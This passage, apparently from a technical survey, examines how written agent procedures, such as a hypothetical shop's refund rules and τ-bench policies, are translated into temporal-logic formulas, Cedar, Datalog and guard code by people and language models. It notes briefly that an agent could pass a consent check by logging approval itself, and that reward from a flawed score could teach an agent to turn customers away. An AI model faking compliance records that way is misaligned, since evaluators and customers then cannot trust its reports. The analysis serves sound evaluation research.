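Writing the formula correctly is a separate problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Ben Greenman and colleagues (2023) used three written surveys and a think-aloud round to study how learners and researchers understand linear temporal logic. Participants translated between English and formulas in both directions, and judged whether particular sequences satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when translating English into formulas, which is what an encoder has to do. Researchers in fields such as formal methods and robotics made mistakes similar to those of the learners.

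Some of the misconceptions they describe would have very different effects at the returns desk:

| Mistake | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "globally" in R5 | $refund \to \mathsf{F}\,confirm$ | Applies only to the first step, so it passes nearly every run with a missing confirmation |
| Leaving out "eventually" in R5 | $\mathsf{G}(refund \to confirm)$ | Requires the confirmation in the same step as the refund, so it flags every refund |
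| Assuming that "until" doesn't require the second event to happen, in R1 | $\neg open\,\mathsf{U}\,id$ | Flags a customer who only asks about opening hours |

The missing "globally" is the most dangerous mistake because the checker then reports near-perfect compliance with R5, which gives nobody a reason to look at the formula. An evaluator would discover the missing "eventually" as soon as a compliant agent paid a refund.

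Templates reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. Christoph Czepa and colleagues (2019) had 215 participants formalize compliance rules in temporal logic, in a query language for event streams, or with ready-made specification patterns. The formalizations that used patterns were more correct overall. Czepa and Uwe Zdun (2019) also tested how well 116 novice software designers understood pattern-based constraints, including those of Declare. The novices often answered incorrectly, and their results didn't differ significantly between the graphical and textual versions. These findings may not carry over to professional encoders, but the shop's manager is probably closer to the novices.

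Combining templates also introduces errors. Kamath and colleagues designed a specification language with a predicate, Before, which requires one call to precede another. They warn that chaining two of these predicates can forbid too much. Suppose the shop adds the rule "Before a refund above 200 dollars, check for a recall and then request approval." An encoder might require an approval request before every large refund and a recall check before every approval request. The second constraint also applies when there is no large refund. If an agent skipped the recall check and requested approval to refund a 60-dollar kettle because the account was marked for fraud, the constraint would flag it, even though the new rule doesn't cover small refunds.

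Their Seq predicate, which requires two calls to happen in order, goes wrong in a different way. On its own, it would demand a recall check and an approval request in every conversation. The correct version ties both steps to the refund. In the notation used earlier for matching customers and orders, with $c_1$ ranging over large refunds, it is:

$$\forall c_1 : \text{large refund}.\ \exists c_2 : \text{request\_approval}.\ \exists c_3 : \text{check\_recall}.\ \ c_3 \prec c_2 \prec c_1$$

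A full encoding would also match the order and the item.

### Two printed formulas

Two formulas that Kamath and colleagues wrote by hand, the identity rule and the refund rule, seemed earlier to leave out part of the τ-bench retail policy. The rest of their paper clears up the question for one of them.

The printed identity formula accepts only a lookup by email. Two other specifications in the paper, a hand-written one for reading a customer's profile and an example for cancelling an order, also accept a lookup by name and zip code. In one case study, a customer gives his name and zip code and asks for an exchange. The system blocks the agent's first attempt to open the order, but the agent then looks him up by name and zip code and completes the exchange. The agent would normally have to open the order to find the item numbers, so the rule in force almost certainly accepted the name and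 zip code lookup too.

The printed formula is therefore probably a shortened illustration, and the tested system probably didn't have this loss. Anyone who copied the formula from the paper would still get false alarms.

The refund formula is harder to excuse. Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation, although it doesn't check that the gift card is an existing one. They had a function that checks whether the customer has a payment method and can use it, but their instructions reserve it for modifying and exchanging items. It may not suit refunds anyway. The policy requires a gift card used for an exchange to cover the price difference, and if the function tests for this, it could reject a refund to an empty card. A function that checked only ownership would work.

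The paper doesn't print the complete specification for the refund tool, so the loss is certain only for the printed condition. The paper's adversarial tests wouldn't have exposed the loss. Two of the 17 retail tests involve a customer who wants a refund sent to the wrong place, but both name a PayPal account. Two others involve a gift card that isn't on the customer's account, but in those tests the customer is changing the payment method for an order.

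The other half of the refund condition calls a function that compares the refund's destination with the *last* payment method on the order, while the policy says the *original* one. These differ if a customer pays with one card and switches to another before the order ships. The policy says that the shop refunds the first card when the customer switches, so a later return should surely go to the second. Using the last method is therefore sensible, but a manager who reviewed only the formula would never learn that someone had made this choice.

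The consent rule has a more serious problem, because an agent that never asked the customer could still pass. The example specification for cancelling an order requires an earlier call to action_confirmed, a tool that records the customer's approval. The agent makes that call itself, so the log shows only that the agent claimed to have approval.

### Several people, one text

Written rules can be ambiguous enough that people who encode them separately get different results. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay and colleagues (2013) asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Each wrote a program to issue tickets for the same recorded drive, using numerical data on the car's speed and the limit. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Giving one group a specification that lawyers had reviewed reduced the variation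 but didn't eliminate it.

Even numerical rules need interpretation before they can be encoded. A speed limit is as precise as R4's 200 dollars, but the programmers still had to decide how much speeding to tolerate and whether a long stretch of it was one offence or hundreds. A grader has to make similar choices about an agent that skips three approvals in one conversation.

For *Encoding Legislation* (2023), Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley had legally trained participants separately encode provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Checking the code against the conventions of the coding language made the encodings considerably more similar, but it didn't resolve ambiguous sentences or provisions that depended on other parts of the act, which needed a legal judgement. Two encodings can also agree because both coders made the same mistake, so agreement is weaker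 evidence that an encoding is correct than a ruling from whoever owns the text.

Similar evidence on agents' procedures would be easy to collect, because several groups have already encoded parts of the τ-bench policies. Running their checkers on the same logs would show how often they disagree. Their published rules already differ on one important case, in which an agent authenticates one customer and then opens another's order. Kamath and colleagues' published identity formula flags the run, while He and colleagues' specifications can pass it.

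### What an encoding costs

Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their approach moves the work of evaluation from labelling answers to writing constraints. Their benchmark reduces the work per task, because each of its twelve templates generates constraints automatically for every difficulty level and seed. A shop can't reuse templates this way, since each of its rules is different. Elkoussy and Perez didn't study how people write constraints, what happens when someone specifies a procedure wrongly, or how errors in constraints affect the scores.

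SOPBench gives some idea of the work involved. Its first version had 92 distinct conditions for 78 service actions in five domains, all designed by hand. Li and colleagues criticise τ-bench as labour-intensive to create, but they automate the writing of test cases, not rules.

Once an encoding exists, checking another thousand conversations costs almost nothing, which is its main advantage over human graders. But the shop has to maintain it. If the shop raises R4's limit for December, someone has to change the formula the same day, or the checker will flag agents for following the new rule.

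Encoding errors do more harm if the shop also trains its agent on the score. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward that gave the compliance score half the weight. If a shop did this with an identity rule that accepted only email lookups, the agent could learn to turn away customers who offered a name and postcode. To measure how much work its encoding takes, the shop could record the hours spent on each rule and the number of corrections after review.

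## Translating single rules into temporal logic with language models

The shop's manager doesn't know the notation, so the shop could use a language model to write its formulas. Most research covers the simplest version of this task, in which a model translates one English sentence into one formula. Given R5, "After a refund, send a confirmation before the conversation ends", it should return $\mathsf{G}(refund \to \mathsf{F}\,confirm)$.

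### Propositions and operators

The model has to find the phrases that describe events, a step researchers call *lifting*, and arrange the operators around them. Lifting turns R5 into "After prop_1, prop_2 before the conversation ends", and adding the operators gives $\mathsf{G}(prop_1 \to \mathsf{F}\,prop_2)$. Someone has to ground both propositions in the log before the formula can be used to check anything. The wording can mislead here, because "confirm" in R1, which is about the customer's identity, and "confirmation" in R5, which is something the agent sends, refer to different tools.

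Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work. nl2spec, by Matthias Cosler and colleagues, prompts a language model to write the formula, assumes someone has already supplied the propositions, and lets a person check the result. NL2TL, by Yongchao Chen and colleagues, uses a large model for lifting, which replaces the specific propositions in a sentence with placeholders, and a small model trained on lifted examples to supply the operators. Lifted sentences look much alike whatever their subject, so a translator trained on robot commands could in principle translate rules about refunds.

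Lifting can go wrong even in short sentences. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, found that models given brief instructions often treated a compound sentence as one proposition. If a model did this to R2 ("state the change and get the customer's explicit yes"), the checker couldn't report which half the agent had skipped. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and spurious propositions, ranged from 25% to 79% with brief instructions and were all above 77% with detailed ones.

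### Scoring a translation

Most evaluations compare the model's formula with a reference formula. The crudest test checks whether the two strings match. A better test checks whether the formulas are logically equivalent, meaning that exactly the same runs satisfy both. An evaluator can also compare the formulas' verdicts on a few sample runs.

The reference for R1 is $\neg open\,\mathsf{W}\,id$. The sample runs in the table below are the compliant coffee-machine run and the version in which the agent opens the order first.

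| Model's formula | Same string? | Equivalent? | Same verdicts on both samples? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg(\neg id\,\mathsf{U}\,(open \wedge \neg id))$ | no | yes | yes | none |
| $\neg open\,\mathsf{U}\,id$ | no | no | yes | false alarm if the customer only asks about opening hours |
| $\mathsf{F}\,id \to (\neg open\,\mathsf{U}\,id)$ | no | no | yes | missed violation if the agent opens an order and never looks anyone up |

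The last formula means "if the agent looks up the customer, it does so before opening an order". It catches the swapped steps but passes an agent that skips the lookup, which is a worse error.

String matching can greatly understate a model's ability. In *VERIFY*, Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026) trained the small open model Llama 3 8B on their dataset. The model's formulas matched the reference string in 4.1% of cases but were equivalent to the reference in 28.2%.

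Equivalence between a model's formula and the reference can be split into two checks, one for each direction of implication. If the reference implies the formula but not the reverse, the formula is too loose and can miss violations but not raise false alarms. If the implication holds only the other way, the formula is too strict and its only errors are false alarms. Danso and colleagues found that the reference implied the model's formula in 34.5% of cases, the formula implied the reference in 31.5%, and both held in 24.4%. By their own definitions, about 10% of the formulas were too loose and 7% too strict, so the errors leaned slightly toward looseness, though they interpret the results as a tendency to be too strict.

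*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that supplies one satisfying and one violating run for each sentence. NL2TL's formulas classified both runs correctly in 46% to 61% of cases, almost exactly the share of its formulas that were correct. English and colleagues take this match as support for using sample runs in place of a reference formula. But NL2TL arranged the operators correctly in every case, so all of its errors were in grounding, and almost any run exposes a wrong proposition. Two runs can fail to expose a wrong operator, as the R1 table shows.

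Reference formulas may be wrong. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four common datasets and removed 18 text-formula pairs, or 5.7%, because the formula was incorrect, trivially true or false, or had a different meaning on finite runs. In one dataset, 76% of the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

### What has improved since 2023

A language model writes a formula one token (a word or symbol, roughly) at a time, choosing from its whole vocabulary, so it can produce strings that aren't formulas. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, prevent this with a method they call GraFT. A parser tracks the formula so far and works out the set $V_t$ of tokens that may legally come next. After "¬", for example, a proposition or an opening bracket is legal, but "W" isn't. The program sets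 the score $z_v$ of every illegal token $v$ to minus infinity, and the probabilities become

$$p'(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u \in V_t} \exp(z_u)} \text{ for } v \in V_t, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This mask cuts the choice from 32,182 tokens to between 1 and 20 at each step. GraFT applies the same mask during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens that the grammar already rules out. For lifting, another small model labels each word with the number of the proposition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. This lets it recognise that "the asset" and "it" refer to the same thing.

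The three test sets contain commands to robots. In the table, "trained" means the training data included 2,000 examples from the test set's own domain, and "held out" means the model trained only on the other two domains. nl2spec had no training examples and ran on GPT-4o mini.

| Test set | nl2spec | NL2TL, trained | GraFT, trained | NL2TL, held out | GraFT, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 78.6% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 60.2% | 63.2% |
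| GLTL | 68.4% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 23.1% | 41.1% |
| Navi | 71.6% | 90.0% | 99.1% | 14.6% | 21.2% |

A shop's procedure would be a held-out domain unless someone wrote thousands of training examples for it. The trained models' scores also overstate how well they translate, because these datasets contain few distinct formulas. The 2,130 sentences in CW share 39 formulas, so a trained model mostly has to recognise which of the 39 a sentence expresses.

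Grounding has improved less. On VLTL-Bench, NL2TL was right 100% of the time when the propositions were already marked, but only 46% to 60% when the system also had to do the lifting and grounding. In the warehouse domain, the best model grounded only 34% of propositions correctly. It had to work out, for instance, that a "glass for alcoholic beverage" was the item *wine_glass*. A returns desk has only seven tools, which should make grounding easier, but its propositions also depend on the tools' arguments and results.

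Other methods guarantee well-formed output without generating text. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier answers multiple-choice questions, and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers. For R1, the questions might be "Does the rule forbid something until something else happens?", "What does it forbid?" and "Until what?" On one robot benchmark, this system made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best local language model trained on the same data. The approach might also suit procedural rules, since most of them fit a few patterns, but it would return a well-formed formula even for R6, which shouldn't have one.

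### Harder sentences

Getting a formula's meaning right remains much harder than getting its grammar right. In *LTLGuard (2026)*, aids including grammar constraints and relevant examples raised the share of syntactically valid formulas produced by Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 10.0% to 92.8%. The share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

Danso and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 306 sentences from the *Little Tricky Logic* study of human misconceptions and 141 from textbooks. They supplied the propositions, so the models only had to arrange the operators. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24.4% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, and only about half were well-formed. The models did much better when they wrote the formula as Python objects, with one constructor for each operator. The paper's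 text gives just over 61% for the strongest models with this method, while its summary table lists a best result of 72%.

The older models lower the average, but a newer one also did poorly. Danso and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 a sample of 56 security requirements, such as rules on when a user must log in again, and between 38% and 59% of its formulas were correct, depending on the prompt. Without the propositions, the range was 40% to 47%. Models released in 2026 may well do better, but the study doesn't include any.

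The security requirements came from VERIFY, which has over 200,000 formulas with English descriptions in 13 domains. Quansah and colleagues generated the formulas with a program and had a language model describe them in English, so this is formal-first data. Their best trained model, a version of DeepSeek Coder, got 31.5% right. Their Llama model's accuracy fell from 35.4% on the simplest formulas to 15.2% on the most deeply nested, and from 28.2% to 7.7% when they trained it without a description of the domain and the propositions.

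VERIFY's descriptions average 55 words and its formulas nearly ten temporal operators, so both are much more complex than R1 or R5. Scores on VERIFY therefore probably understate how well a model would translate a typical procedural rule, but the drop without context is relevant to any organization that gives a model its rules without describing its tools.

### Recurring errors

Quansah and colleagues classified 100 of the Llama model's wrong formulas. In 41, the model misplaced an operator's brackets, and in 28 it confused similar operators, most often "until" with "weak until" or "always" with "eventually". Another 17 had missing or invented propositions, 9 didn't fit the definitions of the propositions, and 5 were malformed.

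The table gives a returns-desk example of four common errors. Except for R3, the rules are new.

| Rule | Correct formula | Mistaken formula | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a customer disputes a charge, make no refund until a supervisor approves | $\mathsf{G}(dispute \to (\neg refund\,\mathsf{W}\,approved))$ | $\mathsf{G}(dispute \to \neg refund)\,\mathsf{W}\,approved$ | Passes every run |
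| First check for a recall, then request approval | $\neg request\,\mathsf{W}\,check$ | $\mathsf{F}\,request \to \mathsf{F}(check \wedge \mathsf{F}\,request)$ | Passes an agent that requests approval, checks for a recall and requests approval again |
| Transfer a customer only if she has asked for a person | $\mathsf{G}(transfer \to \mathsf{O}\,asked)$ | $\mathsf{G}(asked \to \mathsf{F}\,transfer)$ | Passes transfers that nobody asked for |
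| R3: Refund only to a permitted method | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg forbidden$ | $\neg forbidden$ | Checks only the first step |

The first mistake is a misplaced bracket, which makes $dispute \to \neg refund$ apply to a single step. A customer's message and a refund never happen in the same step, so the condition always holds and the checker can't report a violation.

"First" has a strict reading, in which the second event can't happen until the first one has, and a loose reading, in which the two events only have to occur in that order at some point. Saha and colleagues found that the reference formulas in two of their datasets consistently took the loose reading. They argue that a writer who includes "first" probably means it strictly, and they removed the 60 pairs (31%) for which the two readings differ. In an operating procedure, the strict reading is nearly always right, so a model trained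 on these datasets could learn the wrong one. "Before" is similarly ambiguous when a step is a whole turn. To require the lookup in an *earlier* turn, R1 becomes $\neg open\,\mathsf{W}\,(id \wedge \neg open)$.

The mistaken "only if" formula reverses the rule. It passes unrequested transfers and flags an agent that solves the problem after the customer asks for a person. The R3 mistake occurs because procedures rarely include the word "always", although nearly every rule implies it. VERIFY's error categories don't separate either mistake from others, so the 100 cases don't show how common these two mistakes are.

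### From one rule to thirty

If a model translates each rule of a 30-rule policy correctly with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, the chance that all 30 translations are correct is $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$.

| Accuracy per rule | Chance that all 30 are right | Expected number of wrong rules |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.005% | 8.4 |
| 95% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.8% | 94% | 0.06 |

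The independence assumption is almost certainly false, because rules share definitions. If the model defines *refund* as true whenever the agent calls the refund tool, even if the call fails, it gets R2, R3, R4 and R5 wrong together. Shared mistakes make a fully correct policy more likely than 21%, but they also mean that a faulty policy has more faulty rules on average. Without any assumption about how errors relate, the chance that the whole policy is correct could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

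A larger problem is that the 95% comes from translating isolated sentences. Rules in a procedure refer to one another and have exceptions elsewhere in the text. A model given only R4 can translate it perfectly and still produce a formula that is wrong for the shop, because the fraud rule, perhaps two pages later, overrides the recall exception. No sentence-level test would count this as an error. Policy compilers take a whole document as input and are meant to handle such links.

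Saha and colleagues provide some evidence of how much harder longer texts are to translate. They had four language-model generators translate 98 benchmark sentences, averaging 9 words, and 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, averaging 273 words. All four generators produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the sentences but only 25.0% of the sections. When the formulas are not equivalent, at least one must be wrong.

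Their own system uses the disagreements between candidate formulas to improve them. It converts the formulas into state machines, finds runs on which they differ, and has a model judge those runs against the text before the generators try again. In their review, the final formulas met a necessary condition for correctness in 89 of 106 sections (84%). Formulas that meet this condition can still be wrong, and even if 84% of sections were correct, a long policy would contain several errors.

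An evaluator can use disagreement more simply, to decide which rules need a person's attention. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic (2026)* had six models each translate 15 requirements five times and measured how often each model's attempts agreed. At the returns desk, some of five attempts at R2 might require one yes per refund and others one yes per batch, and the engineer would then know to ask the manager.

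## Compiling whole policy documents into checkers

A policy compiler takes a written procedure and a list of the agent's tools, and produces rules that a program can apply. It must decide which tools each rule covers, which logged data the rule's conditions depend on, and how rules on different pages affect one another. Most compilers described here produce rules for software that blocks bad tool calls while the agent works, but a grader could run the same rules over a finished log.

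### MENTOR: a translator and an evaluator

*MENTOR* divides the work among three language-model agents: a translator, an evaluator and an orchestrator.

1. The translator reads the manual and the tool list. It writes temporal formulas for the order of calls and SMT conditions for their arguments.
2. The evaluator writes test trajectories based on the manual and labels each one compliant or non-compliant.
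3. An ordinary program runs the translator's rules on these trajectories and reports every verdict that differs from the label.
4. The translator corrects its rules, or contests the label with an explanation based on the manual, which the evaluator reviews.
5. The orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements by consulting the manual.

The loop ends when every verdict matches its label or after a fixed number of rounds. At the returns desk, it might go like this:

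| Test trajectory | Evaluator's label | Verdict of the translator's rules | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 240-dollar refunds on one approval | violation | pass | The translator makes each large refund use up an approval |
| A 240-dollar refund on a recalled machine, without approval | compliant | violation | The translator adds the recall exception |
| Two refunds after one yes to a list of both | violation | pass | The translator contests the label and the orchestrator decides |
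| A refund to a stranger's gift card | none, because the evaluator never thinks of this case | pass | The error stays in the rules |

The loop handles R4 well because the manual answers both questions about it. R2 doesn't make clear whether one yes can cover a list, so the orchestrator ends up setting the shop's policy. The loop has no step that refers such questions to a person. A shop that uses a loop like this should ask for the list of contested labels, since each is probably a question for the manager.

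The gift-card error goes uncorrected because no test exposes it. The translator and the evaluator also read the same text, and both ran on Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments, so they could easily misread a rule in the same way. *MENTOR* acknowledges that a successful loop gives some evidence that the rules are consistent with the manual, but doesn't prove that they capture every requirement.

To see how much the choice of translating model matters, *MENTOR* had several models write the rules for its Operations domain, which includes tasks such as installing software safely. The table shows how often three agents, guided by each set of rules, completed a task correctly in all three runs.

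| Model that wrote the rules | Llama 3.1 agent | Qwen3 agent | Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9% | 34% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 | 11% | 34% | 55% |

Without rules, the Gemma 4 agent succeeded in all five runs about half the time. That is a harder standard than three runs, so Qwen3.8's rules probably gave it little or no help. *MENTOR* concludes that the loop needs a strong model. The retail results support this less clearly, because the Qwen3 agent succeeded in 46% of cases with Claude Sonnet's rules and 39% with Claude Opus 5's.

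Another experiment in *MENTOR* bears on how much the loop itself contributes. AgentSpec, an existing rule-enforcement system, generates rules by showing a model a few example cases. *MENTOR* gave this generator four or five real test cases per domain and compared its rules with rules that the loop wrote in the same language, using Claude Opus 5 for both. Over 16 combinations of agent and domain, agents did better with the loop's rules in six, worse in seven and equally well in three. A few real labelled cases were therefore about as useful as a loop that invents its own cases. *MENTOR*'s larger gains seem to come from its richer rule language and from the advice it gives agents when it blocks a call.

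### NOMOS: one pass with a model, three without

Yu and colleagues limit the model to a single step. Their compiler, NOMOS, makes four passes over a policy:

1. *Parse.* Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. *Extract.* A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only fill in the form "block these tools when this condition holds", and it has to choose the condition from a fixed list. The pass runs five times, and a majority vote later removes rules that appear in too few of the runs.
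3. *Resolve.* Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the tool list and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. *Materialize.* Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The fixed list has 34 conditions for the three τ²-bench domains. People write the code that evaluates each condition. They also write two tables, one listing the tools that can make each condition true and the other listing the arguments each condition uses. "Automatic" compilation therefore means matching clauses to a list prepared by hand. If a clause needs a condition that isn't on the list, the compiler can't express that clause.

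With the tables, the third pass takes little compute because the program only has to compare lists of names. It needs no theorem prover, SMT solver or language model.

### How "authenticate first" locks the agent out

Suppose the shop closes the gap in R1, which only restricts opening an order, by rewriting it as "Confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else." A model that takes "anything" literally proposes a rule that blocks all seven tools until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. A conversation then goes like this:

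| Agent's call | Identity confirmed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| find_customer(email) | no | blocked |
| find_customer(name, postcode) | no | blocked |
| transfer_to_human(reason) | no | blocked |

Only find_customer can confirm an identity, and the rule blocks it, so the agent can never do anything. A grader that used the same rule would require a successful lookup before every call:

$$\mathsf{G}(call \to \mathsf{Y}\,\mathsf{O}\,id)$$

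The first call in a run has nothing before it, so this formula flags every run that contains a tool call. The weaker formula $\neg call\,\mathsf{W}\,id$ passes a run that starts with a successful lookup, but it flags a run in which the customer mistypes her email and the agent has to look her up twice.

Yu and colleagues found this deadlock in 4 of the 53 rules their model proposed for τ²-bench's retail policy. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, but the proposed rules also blocked the two lookup tools that do this. The third pass repairs such a rule by finding the tools that can make the condition true in the table and removing them from the blocked set.

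At the returns desk, the repair would unblock find_customer but not transfer_to_human. A customer who can't remember which email address she used could then never reach a human agent, even if she were distressed. The third pass wouldn't catch this, because the repaired rule functions as a rule.

### Counting the defects

The model also proposed rules requiring the customer's confirmation before read-only calls. In the airline domain, these rules covered eight lookup and calculation tools, so the customer would have had to confirm before an agent could even check a flight's status. The table lists all the structural defects that Yu and colleagues counted, with equivalent examples from a returns desk.

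| Defect | Returns-desk equivalent | Airline (79 proposed rules) | Retail (53 proposed rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | No lookup until a lookup has succeeded | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only calls | A yes before check_recall | 5 | 0 |
| The condition uses an argument that the tool doesn't have | R3's payment-method check on get_order | 8 | 1 |
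| No tool can ever make the condition true | "Only after a warehouse scan", with no tool for scans | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and the compiler can't narrow it down | "Be careful with fragile items" on all seven tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

Only 10 of the 79 proposed airline rules and 5 of the 53 proposed retail rules survived, but the others weren't necessarily wrong. The five extraction runs mostly proposed the same rules, so the compiler merged 42 airline and 45 retail duplicates. It dropped three more airline rules and one more retail rule because too few runs had proposed them.

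Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler without the checks, using a separate set of proposed rules. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could never work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could never work. With the checks, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could work.

A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 proposed airline rules used an argument that the tool doesn't accept. Another rule required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools, although the airline domain has no authentication tool.

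If a grader's rule allows a tool call only under a condition that can never be true, every run that uses the tool fails, and the evaluator will notice at once. The error is harder to notice when the rule forbids a call under such a condition, because every run passes and appears fully compliant.

The third pass examines mostly one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. Suppose one of the shop's rules requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and another requires it to open the order before looking up the customer, so that it can compare the email addresses. Each rule can work alone, but together they prevent the agent from doing either. Yu and colleagues confirm that a pair of rules like this loads without being flagged. An evaluator could catch the deadlock by combining the two rules into one state machine and checking whether any accepted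 run opens an order.

### Rules that work but are wrong

Other errors produce rules that run but have the wrong meaning. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. In a development version of NOMOS, the compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The reversed rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues found it by replaying the rules on recorded runs.

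One of the final airline rules is too broad. It stops basic economy passengers from changing flights, but also from changing cabins, which the policy permits. In recorded runs that had passed the benchmark, the rule would have blocked 15 calls, all of which changed only the cabin. Yu and colleagues concluded that at least four of these calls were legitimate.

The compiler also leaves rules out. It proposed rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. The final retail rules omit the rule on where refunds may go, which is τ²-bench's equivalent of R3, and the ban on exchanging an item for itself. These two omissions account for 21 of the 40 retail violations that the hand-written checker still found when NOMOS was blocking calls.

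By contrast, the compiler included a reminder to agents to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making the tool call, though this is arguably not a policy rule. It turned the reminder into a rule that compares item counts.

### Generators and critics for Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a pipeline that translates policies into Cedar, a language for writing permit and forbid rules. A program first builds a schema from the tool definitions, listing the actions and fields that a rule may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the rules, and two critics examine them. The "hard" critic runs Cedar's software to find syntax errors, fields that aren't in the schema, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. The "soft" critic is a language model that compares the rules with the original policy. Both critics send their objections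 back to Gemini 3 Pro.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* tests its pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of medical-records tasks. Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark and hand-coded 23 of the rules. The paper reports that its generated rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. Its main evidence is that the generated rules blocked 167 of 300 runs that the hand-coded rules had already made safe by their own measure.

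The block rate is weak evidence of correct coverage. Of the 86 runs that tried to write to a patient's record, the Cedar rules blocked 85. These were ordinary tasks, not attacks, and a single rule forbidding all writing would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each over the whole test, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The agents probably never did either, because the benchmark's tasks were designed without such a policy.

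The Cedar rules may also have missed violations that Hong and colleagues' 23 hand-coded rules caught. When agents used the benchmark's original tools, the hand-coded rules marked 117 of 300 runs (39.0%) as unsafe, while the Cedar rules blocked 91. If both counts cover the same runs, the Cedar rules missed at least 26 unsafe runs.

The comparison also tests more than translating prose, because 14 of the 29 generated rules that blocked something came from the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server. A model had transcribed that code to make the comparison fair. The pipeline doesn't yet handle the order of actions, so it couldn't encode R1 or R5.

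*AutoCedar* (2026) measures correctness more directly. It first works out a formal target from reviewed documents and links each part of the target to its source sentences. A model then writes the Cedar policy. When the policy doesn't meet the target, Cedar's tools return a counterexample, and the model tries again while the target stays fixed. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, the final policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

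In a second test, *AutoCedar* used requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. Its schema could express 85.4% of the access requests, and its policy decided 99.3% of those correctly, so it handled about 85% of all requests correctly. Direct generation handled about 35% correctly, mainly because it decided fewer than half of the expressible requests correctly.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also sells translation into Cedar as part of a commercial product. Its documentation gives the example of converting a plain-language sentence about who may process refunds, and up to what amount, into a Cedar policy. The documentation says the sentence must be "clear and unambiguous", so the writer still has to do the hardest part of the job, which is removing ambiguity.

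### Guard code and Datalog

Some compilers produce ordinary code. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, turn a policy document into guard functions that run before the agent's tool calls and can stop them. Yu and colleagues describe how they check this code. A language model writes examples of compliant and non-compliant calls, the pipeline turns these into tests, and the model regenerates each guard until it passes. The final guards are scored on a separate set of 61 hand-written tests.

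The hand-written tests matter because the generated ones come from a model's reading of the policy, as in *MENTOR*'s loop. Guards that run before a call suit some rules better than others. A guard on get_order can enforce R1, but a guard on refund can't enforce R5, because the confirmation comes after the refund.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, the current version of PCAS, the system whose keyword lists Kang and colleagues criticised. A language model translates the policy into Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. R1 could look like this:

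```
may_open(Order) :- identified(Customer), owns(Customer, Order).
```

The agent may open an order if an identified customer owns it. Using the variable *Customer* in both conditions requires them to refer to the same person, which guards against identifying one customer and opening another's order.

According to Yu and colleagues, people review the Datalog rules, and automatic checks compare them with the source clauses. FORGE can also find rules that contradict or duplicate one another, but Yu and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

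FORGE reportedly raised the number of passing runs from 52 to 88 out of 90, but on only six selected airline and retail tasks. The paper also describes a study on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, which is a much better test of whether the rules interfere with ordinary work.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn a document into logical rules and test a model's statements against them. Expert review of the rules is optional, so a customer could rely on rules that no one has compared with the document.

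### What a proof covers

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, offer the strongest formal guarantee of the compilers described here. In one version of their system, a language model produces three things in order:

1. a formal specification of the policy, written in the proof language Lean
2. a verifier for each rule, which is a program that evaluates the agent's run
3. a machine-checked proof that each verifier agrees exactly with its rule in the specification

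People then only have to review the specification, which is usually shorter and clearer than the code. If the model makes a programming error in a verifier, the proof fails.

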